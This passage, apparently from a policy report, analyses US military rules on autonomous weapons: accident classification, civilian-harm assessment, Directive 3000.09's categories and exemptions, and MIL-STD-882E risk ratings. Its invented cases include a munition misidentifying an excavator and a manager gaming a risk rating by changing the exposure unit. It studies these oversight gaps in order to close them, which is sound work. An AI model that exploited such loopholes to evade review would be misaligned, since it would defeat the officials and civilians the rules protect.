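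The loss of a crewed aircraft is always Class A, but the loss of a drone lighter than about 600 kilograms is Class A only if it kills or maims someone or passes the cost threshold. If a software fault crashes thirty $40,000 drones one at a time, the total loss is $1.2 million, yet every crash is Class D, so none of them requires the managing office to analyse the fault. A rule for autonomous systems could assign the class by the total loss across all crashes involving the same software version.

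### What the exemptions leave out

The combat exemption is narrower than people often assume. It covers damage or injury from the direct action of an enemy, including any that occurs while a crew manoeuvres to avoid hostile fire or a perceived threat. It does not mention harm that American weapons do to other people, and it expressly keeps suspected friendly fire in the record. Another exemption covers sabotage, terrorism and crime.

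These exclusions make sense for a lorry that hits a mine, because the explosion doesn't point to a fault in the lorry. They work less well for software that an enemy can deceive. If a false radio signal steers an American drone into a market, the unit could record the crash as enemy action, and nobody would have to investigate why the drone accepted the signal.

The Pentagon also exempts damage that testers intend or expect. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) applies this exemption to test firings and target drones only if the damage was expected or desired, and happened at a planned time and for anticipated reasons. The condition about reasons is worth copying for AI, because a system can cause the expected damage through an unforeseen error.

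Another Air Force exception is riskier. A commander may send a drone into conditions where the need for the mission outweighs the risk of losing the aircraft, and a resulting loss is "not a reportable mishap". The command's safety office must still email the service's chief of safety with the date, a short account and the name of the official who accepted the risk. That is reasonable for a drone that flies into heavy air defences, but the email does not have to establish why the drone went down, so a loss caused by faulty navigation software could be mistaken for the one the commander had accepted. An undated set of training slides on Army Study Guide, an unofficial website for soldiers, lists a similar exclusion for failure to return from a combat mission, which may be all anyone knows about the loss of a machine with nobody aboard.

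### Changing words in the engineering standard

In the foreword to its *Standard Practice for System Safety* (MIL-STD-882D, 2000), the Department of Defense promised to protect "private and public personnel" from accidental death and injury, and to protect public property. In the standard's 2012 successor, MIL-STD-882E, the department promised to protect "personnel" and no longer mentioned public property. This change in wording does not by itself show that the Pentagon had stopped caring about bystanders.

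The two texts do not support that conclusion. "Private and public personnel" is an odd way to describe bystanders, and may have meant company and government employees. The binding part of both editions requires engineers to consider effects on the public. The foreword is not binding, because a contract that names the 2012 standard without further detail makes only the definitions and general requirements mandatory. However, a later amendment added civilian harm to the foreword, which suggests that officials found the 2012 wording inadequate.

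A less conspicuous change, to the definition of a mishap, probably matters more. The 2000 edition defined a mishap as an "unplanned event" that caused harm, and the 2012 edition changed this to an event that caused "unintentional" harm. An air strike is a planned event, so a bystander's death in one fits the old definition poorly and the new one rather well. The 2012 definition is therefore wider, even though that edition's foreword is narrower. It also covers environmental damage from planned events. If a planned exercise poisons a river, that counts as a mishap even if everyone expected it, but there is no similar clause for people whose deaths were expected.

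The Space and Missile Systems Center, the Air Force's buying office for satellites and rockets, went further in its *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019), which extends safety in space programmes to "freedom from loss of systems and their mission capability". Losing contact with a satellite therefore counts as a mishap, even if nobody is hurt. The office also counts near misses and close calls as mishaps for reporting purposes. The first version of the tailoring, *Tailoring Instructions for MIL-STD-882E* (2012), already listed lost mission capability among the mishaps to prevent, and removed nothing from the standard.

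The Air Force's wording shows that an office can add to "safety" whatever loss it most wants to avoid, though not that the Air Force values satellites above people. Most satellites have no crew, so a definition limited to injuries would leave their safety engineers with little to do after launch. If the same wording were used in a rule for weapons, an interceptor that did not fire because its target was uncertain might count as having lost mission capability, and therefore as a safety failure.

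### The separate record of civilian harm

The Pentagon had no official definition of civilian harm until December 2023. CIVIC (2024), an American group that campaigns for civilians in conflict, reports that the Pentagon had planned to issue its instruction on the subject in the 2022 fiscal year, and that the delay held up every task that depended on the instruction, including changes to doctrine.

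The definition comes from the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (Instruction 3000.17, 2023). The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, criticised it as too narrow because staff have to consider effects beyond casualties and damaged property only as far as practicable. The criticism has merit, since a month-long power cut at a hospital may kill more patients than a bomb would have. But those deaths are much harder to attribute, and a record that combined them with blast deaths would be difficult to compare from year to year.

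The assessment procedure differs greatly from an accident inquiry. A report can come from a pilot, a journalist, an aid group or a relative. Staff compare it with the military's records of where and when it struck, with video, and with whatever the source can provide. They then decide whether an American operation more likely than not caused the harm. Officers have long called a report "credible" when it passes that test. According to NTD's *Pentagon Publishes New Guidance to Limit Civilian War Casualties*, assessments must begin promptly and be based on the information available at the time. The commander can then order a formal investigation or offer the family a payment. The Lieber Institute's *The U.S. DoD's New Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Policy* notes that regional commanders keep considerable discretion over this process.

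A defence secretary can amend or cancel the instruction, but not the law behind it. In the defence act for the 2019 fiscal year, Congress required a policy on civilian casualties. The procedure also needs staff, and in 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the offices that carried out much of it.

Official counts under the "more likely than not" test have been far lower than independent ones. The American-led coalition against Islamic State has acknowledged killing about 1,400 civilians in Iraq and Syria since 2014. Airwars, a British group that collects local reports of civilian deaths, puts the likely number at roughly 8,200 to 13,200. For 2020, the Pentagon reported 23 civilians killed in all its operations, while Airwars counted at least 102.

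Some of the difference comes from access to evidence. Airwars relies on local media, social media and witnesses, who can see the bodies but not always whose aircraft dropped the bomb. The military knows where it struck but has seldom sent anyone to the site. The test itself adds to the difference. If there were 100 reports of one death each, and the evidence made it 40% likely in each case that an American strike was responsible, none would pass. The official count would be zero, although the best estimate would be 40 deaths. If each were 60% likely, all would pass, and the count of 100 would be too high. Where troops rarely visit the site and the evidence stays thin, the official count will usually be too low. The Pentagon could keep the test and still correct the misleading impression its count gives by publishing how many reports it set aside for lack of evidence.

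The accident record is easier to use than the civilian casualty record because it includes a rate. On 11 August, Naval Safety Command's running tally (2026) listed 13 Class A aviation mishaps for the fiscal year, against 10 at the same point a year earlier. The rate had risen from 1.55 to 2.09 per 100,000 flight hours, so an admiral can see how much more dangerous flying has become. The Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties lists deaths without a comparable rate, so a commander who has just installed targeting software can't tell from it whether strikes have become more or less accurate.

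### Five events under the rules

The differences are easiest to see in invented cases:

- **Test crash:** a $3 million prototype drone loses its way on a test range and crashes, hurting nobody.
- **Friendly fire:** an autonomous air-defence system shoots down an allied aircraft and kills the pilot.
- **Misidentified house:** software lists a family's home as a command post, an officer approves the strike, and a guided bomb kills the family.
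- **Lawful strike:** a missile destroys a real command post and kills three neighbours, whose deaths the planners expected and judged proportionate.
- **Near miss:** an autonomous interceptor selects an airliner as its target, and the operator cancels the launch in time.

| Event | Mishap under Instruction 6055.07 | Mishap under MIL-STD-882E | Unintended engagement under Directive 3000.09 | Civilian harm under Instruction 3000.17 | Legal investigation |
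|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test crash | Yes, Class A | Yes | No | No | Yes, because an aircraft was lost |
| Friendly fire | Yes, Class A | Yes | Yes | No | Always |
| Misidentified house | Arguable | Arguable | No, the directive does not cover the software | Yes | If a commander orders one or suspects a violation |
| Lawful strike | Arguable, but not in practice | Arguable, but not in practice | No | Yes | Normally none |
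| Near miss | No | No, but a hazard to log | No | No | No |

The entries for the house are arguable because Instruction 6055.07 does not define "intended", and the officer meant to destroy the building but not to kill a family. No exemption plainly applies, since an American bomb is not enemy action, so on a literal reading the strike is a Class A mishap. The military has not treated such strikes as mishaps. After the mistaken Kabul strike of August 2021, the Pentagon gave the inquiry to the Air Force's inspector general, who found confirmation bias and communication breakdowns but no violation of the law.

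The same literal reading would also make the lawful strike a mishap, because the planners expected the neighbours' deaths but did not intend them. Nobody applies the rule that way, and safety boards would have more cases than they could handle if they did. A drafter can settle both cases by defining a mishap as harm that nobody "intended or expected", and adding that harm from a mistake about the target's identity is always unintended. The three expected deaths would then stay out of the accident record. If the missile killed twelve neighbours instead of three, the other nine deaths would be recorded, and someone would have to find out why the estimate was wrong.

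At present, only the test crash and the friendly fire are certain to receive an engineering inquiry. Staff assess whether the strike on the house and the lawful strike killed civilians and whether American forces were responsible, but they do not have to investigate which training data led the software to mistake a home for a headquarters. For the near miss with the airliner, the Department of Defense only advises units to consider following their own service's guidance. The Air Force requires all personnel to report hazards they identify, so its crews should report such a near miss if they recognise the cancelled launch as a hazard rather than as the system working as designed.

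Near misses matter more as machines take over decisions. Suppose an interceptor selects the wrong aircraft ten times in every thousand alerts, and its operators cancel nine of those ten launches. The accident record shows one failure per thousand. A commander who sees that figure may decide that the system is reliable enough to fire without waiting for the operators, and failures would then rise to ten per thousand. The cancelled launches were evidence of the higher rate, but no accident rule required anyone to count them. The space programme's wording would have required it, because it treats close calls as reportable mishaps.

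### Separate inquiries or a shared one

There are good reasons to keep accident inquiries separate from questions of blame. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Pentagon cannot use what those witnesses say in confidence to discipline anyone or to decide a lawsuit. A technician who skipped a check can therefore admit it, and the next crew benefits. The protection also covers the investigators' own analysis and conclusions. The public may wait more than thirty years for the findings unless a safety centre removes everything that identifies the accident. Even the leaders of the congressional armed services committees see protected material only at a briefing.

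Keeping a safety investigation secret would be hard to defend after a strike on a house. The family needs to know what happened, and a prosecutor may need the evidence. Calling the strike a mishap also makes it sound like a routine equipment fault, and could let a commander who ignored a warning blame the software. A separate legal investigation collects evidence for claims, discipline and public release. Air Force commanders are not allowed to use the safety report to decide whether to open a legal investigation.

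The argument for joining the inquiries starts with friendly fire, which the Pentagon already requires two separate teams to investigate, one to prevent a recurrence and the other to establish responsibility. Nobody serves on both. If a targeting program mistakes an allied convoy for the enemy, a safety board investigates the soldiers' deaths and the office that manages the system carries out an analysis. Neither is certain to happen if the program mistakes a minibus full of civilians for the enemy, even though the software fault is identical and the privilege that protects witnesses in the first case could also protect them in the second.

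Better learning within the civilian-harm system would close only part of this gap. The Department of Defense's 2022 *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* includes plans for a centre to analyse past harm and teams to challenge doubtful target identifications. These measures could improve how staffs plan strikes, but they would not require the people who maintain a model to retrain it.

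The argument for a shared engineering inquiry is stronger than the argument for merging the legal and safety investigations. Legal and safety investigators can keep separate staffs, and witnesses can keep their confidentiality. But both sets of investigators need the same raw record of what the machine detected, how it classified the target, what confidence level it assigned and when the operator acted. Existing rules make this feasible, since safety investigators must already pass factual material to other investigators, and the privilege does not cover uninterpreted flight-recorder data. A rule could treat a weapon's decision logs the same way and require the managing office to analyse every misidentified target and every cancelled launch against a protected person or object, whichever other inquiry is under way and whether or not anybody died.

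## Which systems the rule covers

A duty to preserve a weapon's decision logs does nothing for a system that the rule does not treat as a weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, a system's classification settles which tests it must pass and whether senior officials have to approve it. The Department of Defense's 2023 text treats eight kinds of system as follows:

| System | Directive's testing and design rules | Approval by senior officials |
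|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Drone that can attack only targets an operator has picked | Yes | No |
| Supervised interceptor protecting a staffed base from a sudden drone attack | Yes | No |
| Supervised gun protecting an uncrewed boat from enemy boats | Yes | No |
| Automatic jammer used against enemy equipment | Yes | No |
| Unarmed drone that searches for targets | No | No |
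| Autonomous cyber weapon | No | No |
| Headquarters software that ranks buildings as targets | No | No |

The directive's duties do not apply to the systems in the last three rows. Forces must still obey the law of war when they use these systems, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI cover any AI in them.

### The aim of the directive

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive's first edition in November 2012. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. The directive does not ban any type of them, but Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote it for 2023, recalls that people had misread it. Campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many officials believed it had banned them. The 2023 edition appears to be the latest public one as of early December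 2026, although the White House had ordered an update by early September.

The rule's stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Every weapon it covers, including semi-autonomous ones, must be tested realistically against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get operator input. Operators need controls they can understand, and the armed services must certify that they have trained the operators. Software changes require more testing.

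Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 edition, compared it line by line with the 2023 edition in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The 2012 text required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre considers a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war. The directive leaves the decision about how much confidence is sufficient to the Pentagon's research office, which oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The 2023 edition is stricter in that it also limits the area in which a weapon can operate, while the 2012 edition limited only how long it could operate.

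The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, referred to intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 definition has only "an operator". This change has no effect at present, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. If a later edition dropped that entry, however, an AI agent could arguably be the operator, and a weapon that took its targets from the agent would count as semi-autonomous.

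### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon that needs senior review must pass it twice. The under secretaries for policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff first decide whether it can enter formal development, which follows research and early prototyping. Before the weapon goes into operational use, the three decide again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. A prototype that a unit takes to war counts as being in operational use, so it also needs the second approval.

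These officials check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that its design accounts for risks to "non-targets", and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Horowitz describes the review as a simple checklist of rules that already existed. An approved weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer applies. Scharre considered this requirement one of the most consequential additions of 2023.

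The exemptions cover much of what armed forces already use. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review if the Pentagon does not intend them to select targets in any mode. Supervised systems that defend staffed bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they fire only at "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. But a crewed aircraft is equipment, so this exemption covers systems that can kill a pilot by mistake.

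The interceptor that protects the base beside the village falls under this exemption. Its makers must test it and lawyers must review it, but the three senior officials do not have to check whether its design accounts for the people its debris could fall on. The 2023 edition also removed a requirement that the weapon be at the site it protects, where, Scharre notes, soldiers could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned.

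Horowitz defends the exemption on the grounds that such systems have existed for decades and ordinary reviews are enough. That is persuasive for a gun whose behaviour the navy has known since 1980, but less so for a new interceptor that uses a trained model to tell drones from other aircraft. The exemption covers both because it depends on the weapon's role, regardless of how the weapon recognises a target.

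Another exemption, new in 2023, covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre noticed that it lacks the condition about sudden or massed attacks. A gun on an uncrewed patrol boat can therefore avoid senior review even if its operator has time to spare and nobody aboard is in danger. If the gun misidentifies a fishing boat as an attacker, it could kill the fishing crew to protect an unoccupied vessel. A drafter who wants to put people before equipment should start by deleting this exemption.

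The service that wants the weapon also makes the first decision about its category. It must document why it thinks no senior review is necessary, and a working group of officials from across the Pentagon will advise only if the service asks. The decision depends heavily on how the service says it intends to use the weapon. Commanders may not later use an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption without approval, but outsiders may find it hard to tell when they do. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator fully performs the strikes of its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya without a data link to its operator, which led some analysts to call it fully autonomous. STM disputes this, according to Just Security.

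### Urgent need, and the record of use

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The directive does not define such a need or say when a waiver expires. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a significant loophole. The loophole is limited, because the testing rules and the services' legal reviews still apply. But a waiver removes the approvals, and with them the chance for someone outside the programme to refuse.

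Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver to the U.S. Congress within 30 days of issuing it, with the reasons, a description of the system and the expected duration. The requirement does not let Congress veto a waiver, and a unit could use the weapon for a month before any legislator heard of it.

The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has applied the review. In March 2019, more than six years after the rule's first edition, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that officials then stopped saying whether any had. One official said in August 2023 that the process had started but that the details were classified. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise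 autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department was still disclosing little in June.

The defence act for the 2025 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to give Congress's defence committees an annual list of the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved, exempted by waiver or begun to review (DefenseScoop, 2024). The first list was due on 31 December 2025. Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, had seen no reports by July 2026 that the United States was deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but had seen no direct denial from the Pentagon either.

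The 2019 figure of zero is hard to interpret, and it doesn't show whether the review has ever stopped a dangerous weapon. The exemptions may have covered everything the services wanted, or programme managers may have avoided autonomy because they thought the directive forbade it. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old text did not make clear whom to ask, so some managers may not have known how to apply.

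### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's best-known requirement is that designers make weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". This wording did not change in 2023. A separate clause requires the people who authorise or operate a weapon to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Neither passage requires anyone to approve each target.

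According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the standard calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Someone has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The word "appropriate" in the standard is flexible on purpose. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's primer, explains that the right level of human involvement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

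Horowitz gives examples that show how far the judgment can move from the shot:

- **Ship's gun:** the crew normally control the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft. If more threats arrive than a person can follow, the operator switches it to automatic. The judgment lies in the commander's permission to use the gun and the operator's decision to switch modes.
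- **Air-to-air missile:** a future missile might use AI to find its target after launch, with no way to call it back. A commander has authorised force and an operator has fired, so Horowitz considers the standard met.
- **Uncrewed aircraft:** a commander might send an aircraft to hunt enemy bombers, leaving it to identify them and launch its own missiles. Horowitz calls this a harder case but still finds human judgment in the commander's order, and holds the commander accountable for the result.

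An autonomous tank would be harder still, because it would meet more kinds of people and objects. Horowitz expects it would need closer oversight and a more limited mission.

These examples show that the standard can be met without a person watching each attack, but not how old or general the commander's decision can be. If the commander may send the aircraft out for an hour, the same reasoning might allow a day or a week. The directive limits the attack to a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, but those intentions could cover a week. The directive also does not state what the commander must know about the area, or what changes there would require a new decision.

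The United States has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners prefer, because many existing guided weapons would not meet it. That is a fair objection to a rule that would outlaw a working missile defence. But a standard loose enough to allow every weapon already in service gives engineers little idea of what to change in the next one. Other governments face the same problem. Britain uses "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states at the United Nations talks in March 2026 wanted a binding requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Adding "control" could matter a good deal, because a commander can exercise judgment before launching a missile but can hardly control it afterwards if nobody can recall it.

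*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defence. The group worries that an operator with less time would approve attacks without judging them. A five-second minimum would prevent the fastest approvals, but the Israeli officers who described spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender would have easily met it. A minimum time works better with a list of what the operator must check in that time.

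### "Always in the loop"

Except for nuclear weapons, American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The phrase does not appear in the directive, and Horowitz says the omission was intentional. Pentagon officials have helped to spread the mistaken belief. One told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026 that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

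Horowitz traces the confusion to two meanings of having a human "in the loop". In the operational sense, it means that someone authorises the mission and sends the forces, which is always the case, while in the tactical sense it means that someone approves each individual attack. An official can truthfully promise a human in the loop in the operational sense while listeners think someone will approve each attack.

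The targeting doctrine of April 2026 makes it harder to tell which systems the rule covers, because it forecasts systems where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine classifies current practice as "human in the loop" because a human initiates actions. The Pentagon promised a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

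Whether a system has a "human in the loop" depends on which decisions count as critical. Software may add a building to the target list, rank it and assign an aircraft while an officer monitors every stage but makes no decision until the final approval. An official can still call this a human in the loop if only the approval counts as critical, but not if the listing does too. A rule that uses the phrase should therefore name the decisions that a person must make.

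The doctrine is more cautious than its most quoted line suggests. It warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It adds material on civilian harm and suggests that AI could compare data from several platforms to verify information. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. The latest public edition is from 2018, so outsiders cannot check what "monitoring" involves.

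### The software that makes the list

The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and it uses a separate Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system". This exclusion leaves out decision-support software, though the directive covers the same functions when a weapon performs them. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out possible targets to an operator or rank selected ones by priority. A drone that marks three lorries on its operator's screen must therefore pass realistic tests and have controls that the operator understands, but the directive does not require this of a headquarters program that marks 300 buildings, although one error in the program's model could affect dozens of strikes.

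A program's ranking can exclude most possible targets even when, as the usual justification goes, a person still decides. Suppose a program ranks 300 buildings and the staff have enough aircraft for 30 strikes tonight. They work down from the top of the list, reject six buildings, and stop when they have approved 30. The staff formally chose every target, but they never looked at the other 264 buildings, however important some of those might be.

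Software of this kind also complicates the directive's aim of reducing unintended engagements. If a program wrongly labels a house as a headquarters and the commander orders a strike on it, the bomb hits the building the commander meant to hit, so the error may not show up in a test for unintended engagements. Extending the directive to such software would therefore achieve less than it seems unless the definition of an unintended engagement also covered attacks that result from mistaken identification.

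Other checks are also limited. The Congressional Research Service noted in April 2026 that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability. In June, Gallego asked which civilian-harm staff were responsible for the risks of decision-support systems, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's office for autonomous weapons, had any civilian-harm staff of its own. About a week later, he told NOTUS that the defence secretary's office had not replied.

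Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) want the definition to cover software. They argue that the directive's test was always about function, so it should not matter whether a munition or the program commanding it selects and attacks the target. They point to Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions and one small attack drone can need three to six people. They argue that only software can coordinate such a force at scale, and they expect it eventually to make every decision from detecting a target to choosing the weapon. The Pentagon made its Maven targeting software a formal programme in March 2026. Bondar and Mande want autonomy to spread faster, with testing and accountability applied at the point where the decision is made.

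Their definition, however, covers only agents that can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". It would exclude a program that recommends targets but cannot release a weapon until an officer clicks "approve", which is the kind of program at issue in Gaza. Elsewhere they write that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include the program that recommends targets, but perhaps also software that forecasts the weather or plans fuel deliveries. A lawyer applying the proposal would have to choose between these two definitions.

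The burden of review is another difficulty. Developers may update targeting software every few weeks, and under the present rules a large enough change to an approved system's algorithms sends it back to senior officials for two more reviews. The officials would soon have to choose between approving very broad categories in advance and delaying corrections, including ones that make the software safer. Horowitz already complains that fear of the directive's bureaucracy delays useful weapons.

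Separating the duties would reduce both problems. The directive's rules on testing, controls and training could apply to any program that names or ranks targets for attack, whether or not a person approves the result. Senior review could apply only to programs that can pass a target to a weapon without that approval. There would still be disputes over borderline cases, such as a program that only translates intercepted calls, but fewer than if the rule covered anything that can lead to a kill.

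### One vehicle, two readings

Tan would keep the directive's categories but clarify them. Tan asks the Pentagon to decide which category covers "agentic" systems, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of steps and propose courses of action to commanders. Tan also wants a clearer definition of the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. Under the directive, this can be, for example, a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class such as one model of tank. Tan asks what happens if the formation breaks up before the weapons arrive.

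In a version of that case with invented details, a captain spends three minutes studying video of eight tanks on a road, selects the formation, and launches eight munitions at 10:00. By the time they arrive at 10:20, the tanks have scattered. One munition detects a farmer's tracked excavator under a tarpaulin beside a barn and classifies it as a tank.

The captain's order and the directive's wording are the same in both columns below. The directive does not assign blame for errors, so the last row is inferred from the duties it imposes.

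| | The group is the eight tanks, wherever they go | The group ceased to exist when the tanks scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Category of a munition that keeps searching by itself | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Senior review | None | Two approvals, unless waived |
| Who checks the vehicle by the barn | Nobody | The captain, if the munition asks for a new decision. If it has approval to search alone, nobody |
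| Time for the check | Three minutes, 20 minutes earlier, on different vehicles | About 15 seconds, if all eight munitions report a possible tank within two minutes |
| Who answers for the error | Mainly the captain, who selected the group, and the office that supplied the software | The commander who allowed an unapproved use or, if the use had approval, the senior officials as well as the captain |

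The strike is an unintended engagement on either reading of "group", because nobody meant to attack an excavator, but the readings differ in what they require beforehand. If the group is the eight tanks wherever they go, the captain's three minutes would easily satisfy a five-second rule, even though the captain spent none of that time looking at the barn. If the group ended when the tanks scattered, someone must either look again or have already asked about the risk to things like excavators and approved a weapon that searches on its own.

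Under the stricter reading, a munition without approval to search alone has to break off if jamming cuts the link, and the enemy learns that it can save its tanks by scattering them and using jamming. Armed forces want autonomy largely for such situations. Meeting Tan's request for a clearer definition would make the Pentagon face this trade-off openly, but Tan does not propose where the boundary should be. Even a tight definition of a target group would leave the headquarters software outside the rule.

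Continuous tracking is a better test than a time limit on the captain's selection, because no single limit suits every target. A tank can reach a village in five minutes, while a warship under repair may stay in the same dock for a month. If sensors have followed one of the eight tanks from the road to the barn without losing it, that tank is still the object the captain chose. Once they lose it, the munition has to identify a target again, and the rule should treat that as a new selection.

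## Assessing the risk of a system that learns

A munition that has to identify its target a second time will sometimes choose wrongly, and an official has to accept that risk before troops can use the munition. The official needs an estimate of how often it will err and how much harm an error would do. American weapons programmes make this estimate with the Department of Defense's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. The standard contained no guidance on machine learning when Green reviewed it in 2023, so engineers have had to adapt a general procedure.

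### From hazard to risk level

Engineers list everything about a system that could lead to a mishap and enter each hazard in a log that both the contractor and the government can read. They rate each hazard for severity and probability and look up the risk level in a matrix. Then they estimate how much each possible safeguard would reduce the risk, choose which to use, and test or analyze them to check that they work. An official accepts whatever risk remains. The office that manages the system keeps the log as long as the system is in service.

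The standard has four severity categories: Catastrophic, Critical, Marginal and Negligible. Their criteria for injuries closely follow those of accident Classes A to D, so one death is enough to make a hazard Catastrophic. A financial loss is Catastrophic at $10 million or more, Critical from $1 million and Marginal from $100,000. Environmental damage is Catastrophic if it is significant and irreversible, Critical if it is significant but reversible, and Marginal if it is moderate and reversible. A hazard belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria.

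| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

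A sixth probability level, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard no longer exists, so training and warnings alone cannot achieve it. The numbers in the first column are an example from a non-binding appendix. A programme may define the levels differently if it documents the figures, and it also chooses the unit of exposure, such as launches, flight hours or years of service.

The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible official is willing to accept without further safeguards, so a rating in the matrix determines which official decides but never forbids a system. A separate Pentagon instruction names the officials. Hardware AI Review's *What Is MIL-STD-882E?*, an unsigned guide for engineers, describes the usual arrangement. The programme manager accepts Medium risks, the executive above that manager accepts Serious risks, and the senior official who decides whether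 the programme may proceed accepts High risks. A representative of the system's users must also agree to Serious and High risks, but the standard provides no such representative for civilians.

### One munition, assessed twice

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. In this invented example, an army plans to launch 5,000 of them. The engineers first consider only the risk to the crew. The worst hazard is a warhead exploding at the launcher, and they estimate from their analysis of the fuze that the chance of a death is one in two million per launch.

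They then add bystanders. In trials, the munition picked the wrong object in 2% of launches, and the operator aborted 80% of those attacks in time. The engineers assume that half of the remaining wrong attacks would kill someone:

*0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one fatal error in 500 launches*

| | Crew only | Bystanders included |
|---|---|---|
| Worst hazard | Warhead explodes at the launcher | Munition attacks an occupied civilian vehicle |
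| Chance of a fatal mishap per launch | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500 |
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Probability | Improbable | Occasional |
| Risk level | Medium | High |
| Who usually accepts it | Programme manager | Senior official who decides whether the programme may proceed |
| Users' agreement | Not required | Required |
| Expected fatal mishaps in 5,000 launches | 0.0025 | 10 |

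The munition is the same in both columns. The crew-only assessment is also incomplete under the 2012 text, which already required engineers to consider effects on the public. Even the second assessment leaves out bystanders who die when the munition hits the right target, if the planners expected those deaths.

A programme manager who wanted to keep the decision away from the most senior official could easily lower the risk rating. If each munition flies for four hours, one fatal error in 500 launches is one in 2,000 flight hours. Counting by flight hour instead of by launch therefore moves the hazard from Occasional to Remote, and the risk from High to Serious, without making anyone safer. Cutting the rate of wrong choices from 2% to 0.9% has the same effect on the rating. That is a real improvement, but the army should still expect four or five fatal errors in 5,000 launches. The Remote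 band is so wide that a munition a thousand times safer could get the same rating. A rule for weapons should require programmes to count errors per launch and to state the expected number of deaths over the whole planned use next to the risk level.

The Pentagon issued a newer version of the standard, Change 1, on 27 September 2023, but it would not change these ratings. The list of changes in Hales (2023), *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, includes the wording on civilian harm but not the risk tables. The plan behind the amendment had asked for safety reviews to cover features such as aborting a weapon after launch or adjusting the size of its explosion, but the list mentions none of these.

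The Pentagon has also considered replacing the standard. According to Hales, a working group identified 31 civilian standards and found only one worth a full evaluation. The group rejected that one too, partly because it did not require anyone's approval before people were exposed to a hazard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that the group's technical staff had found 62 gaps in the existing text, and that a revision F would follow only if the group recommended it and a higher council approved. Revision F had apparently not appeared by June 2026, when GlobalSpec's commercial catalogue of standards still listed the amended 2012 edition as the most current (*MIL-STD-882E Change 1*, 2023).

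### Software that acts and software that advises

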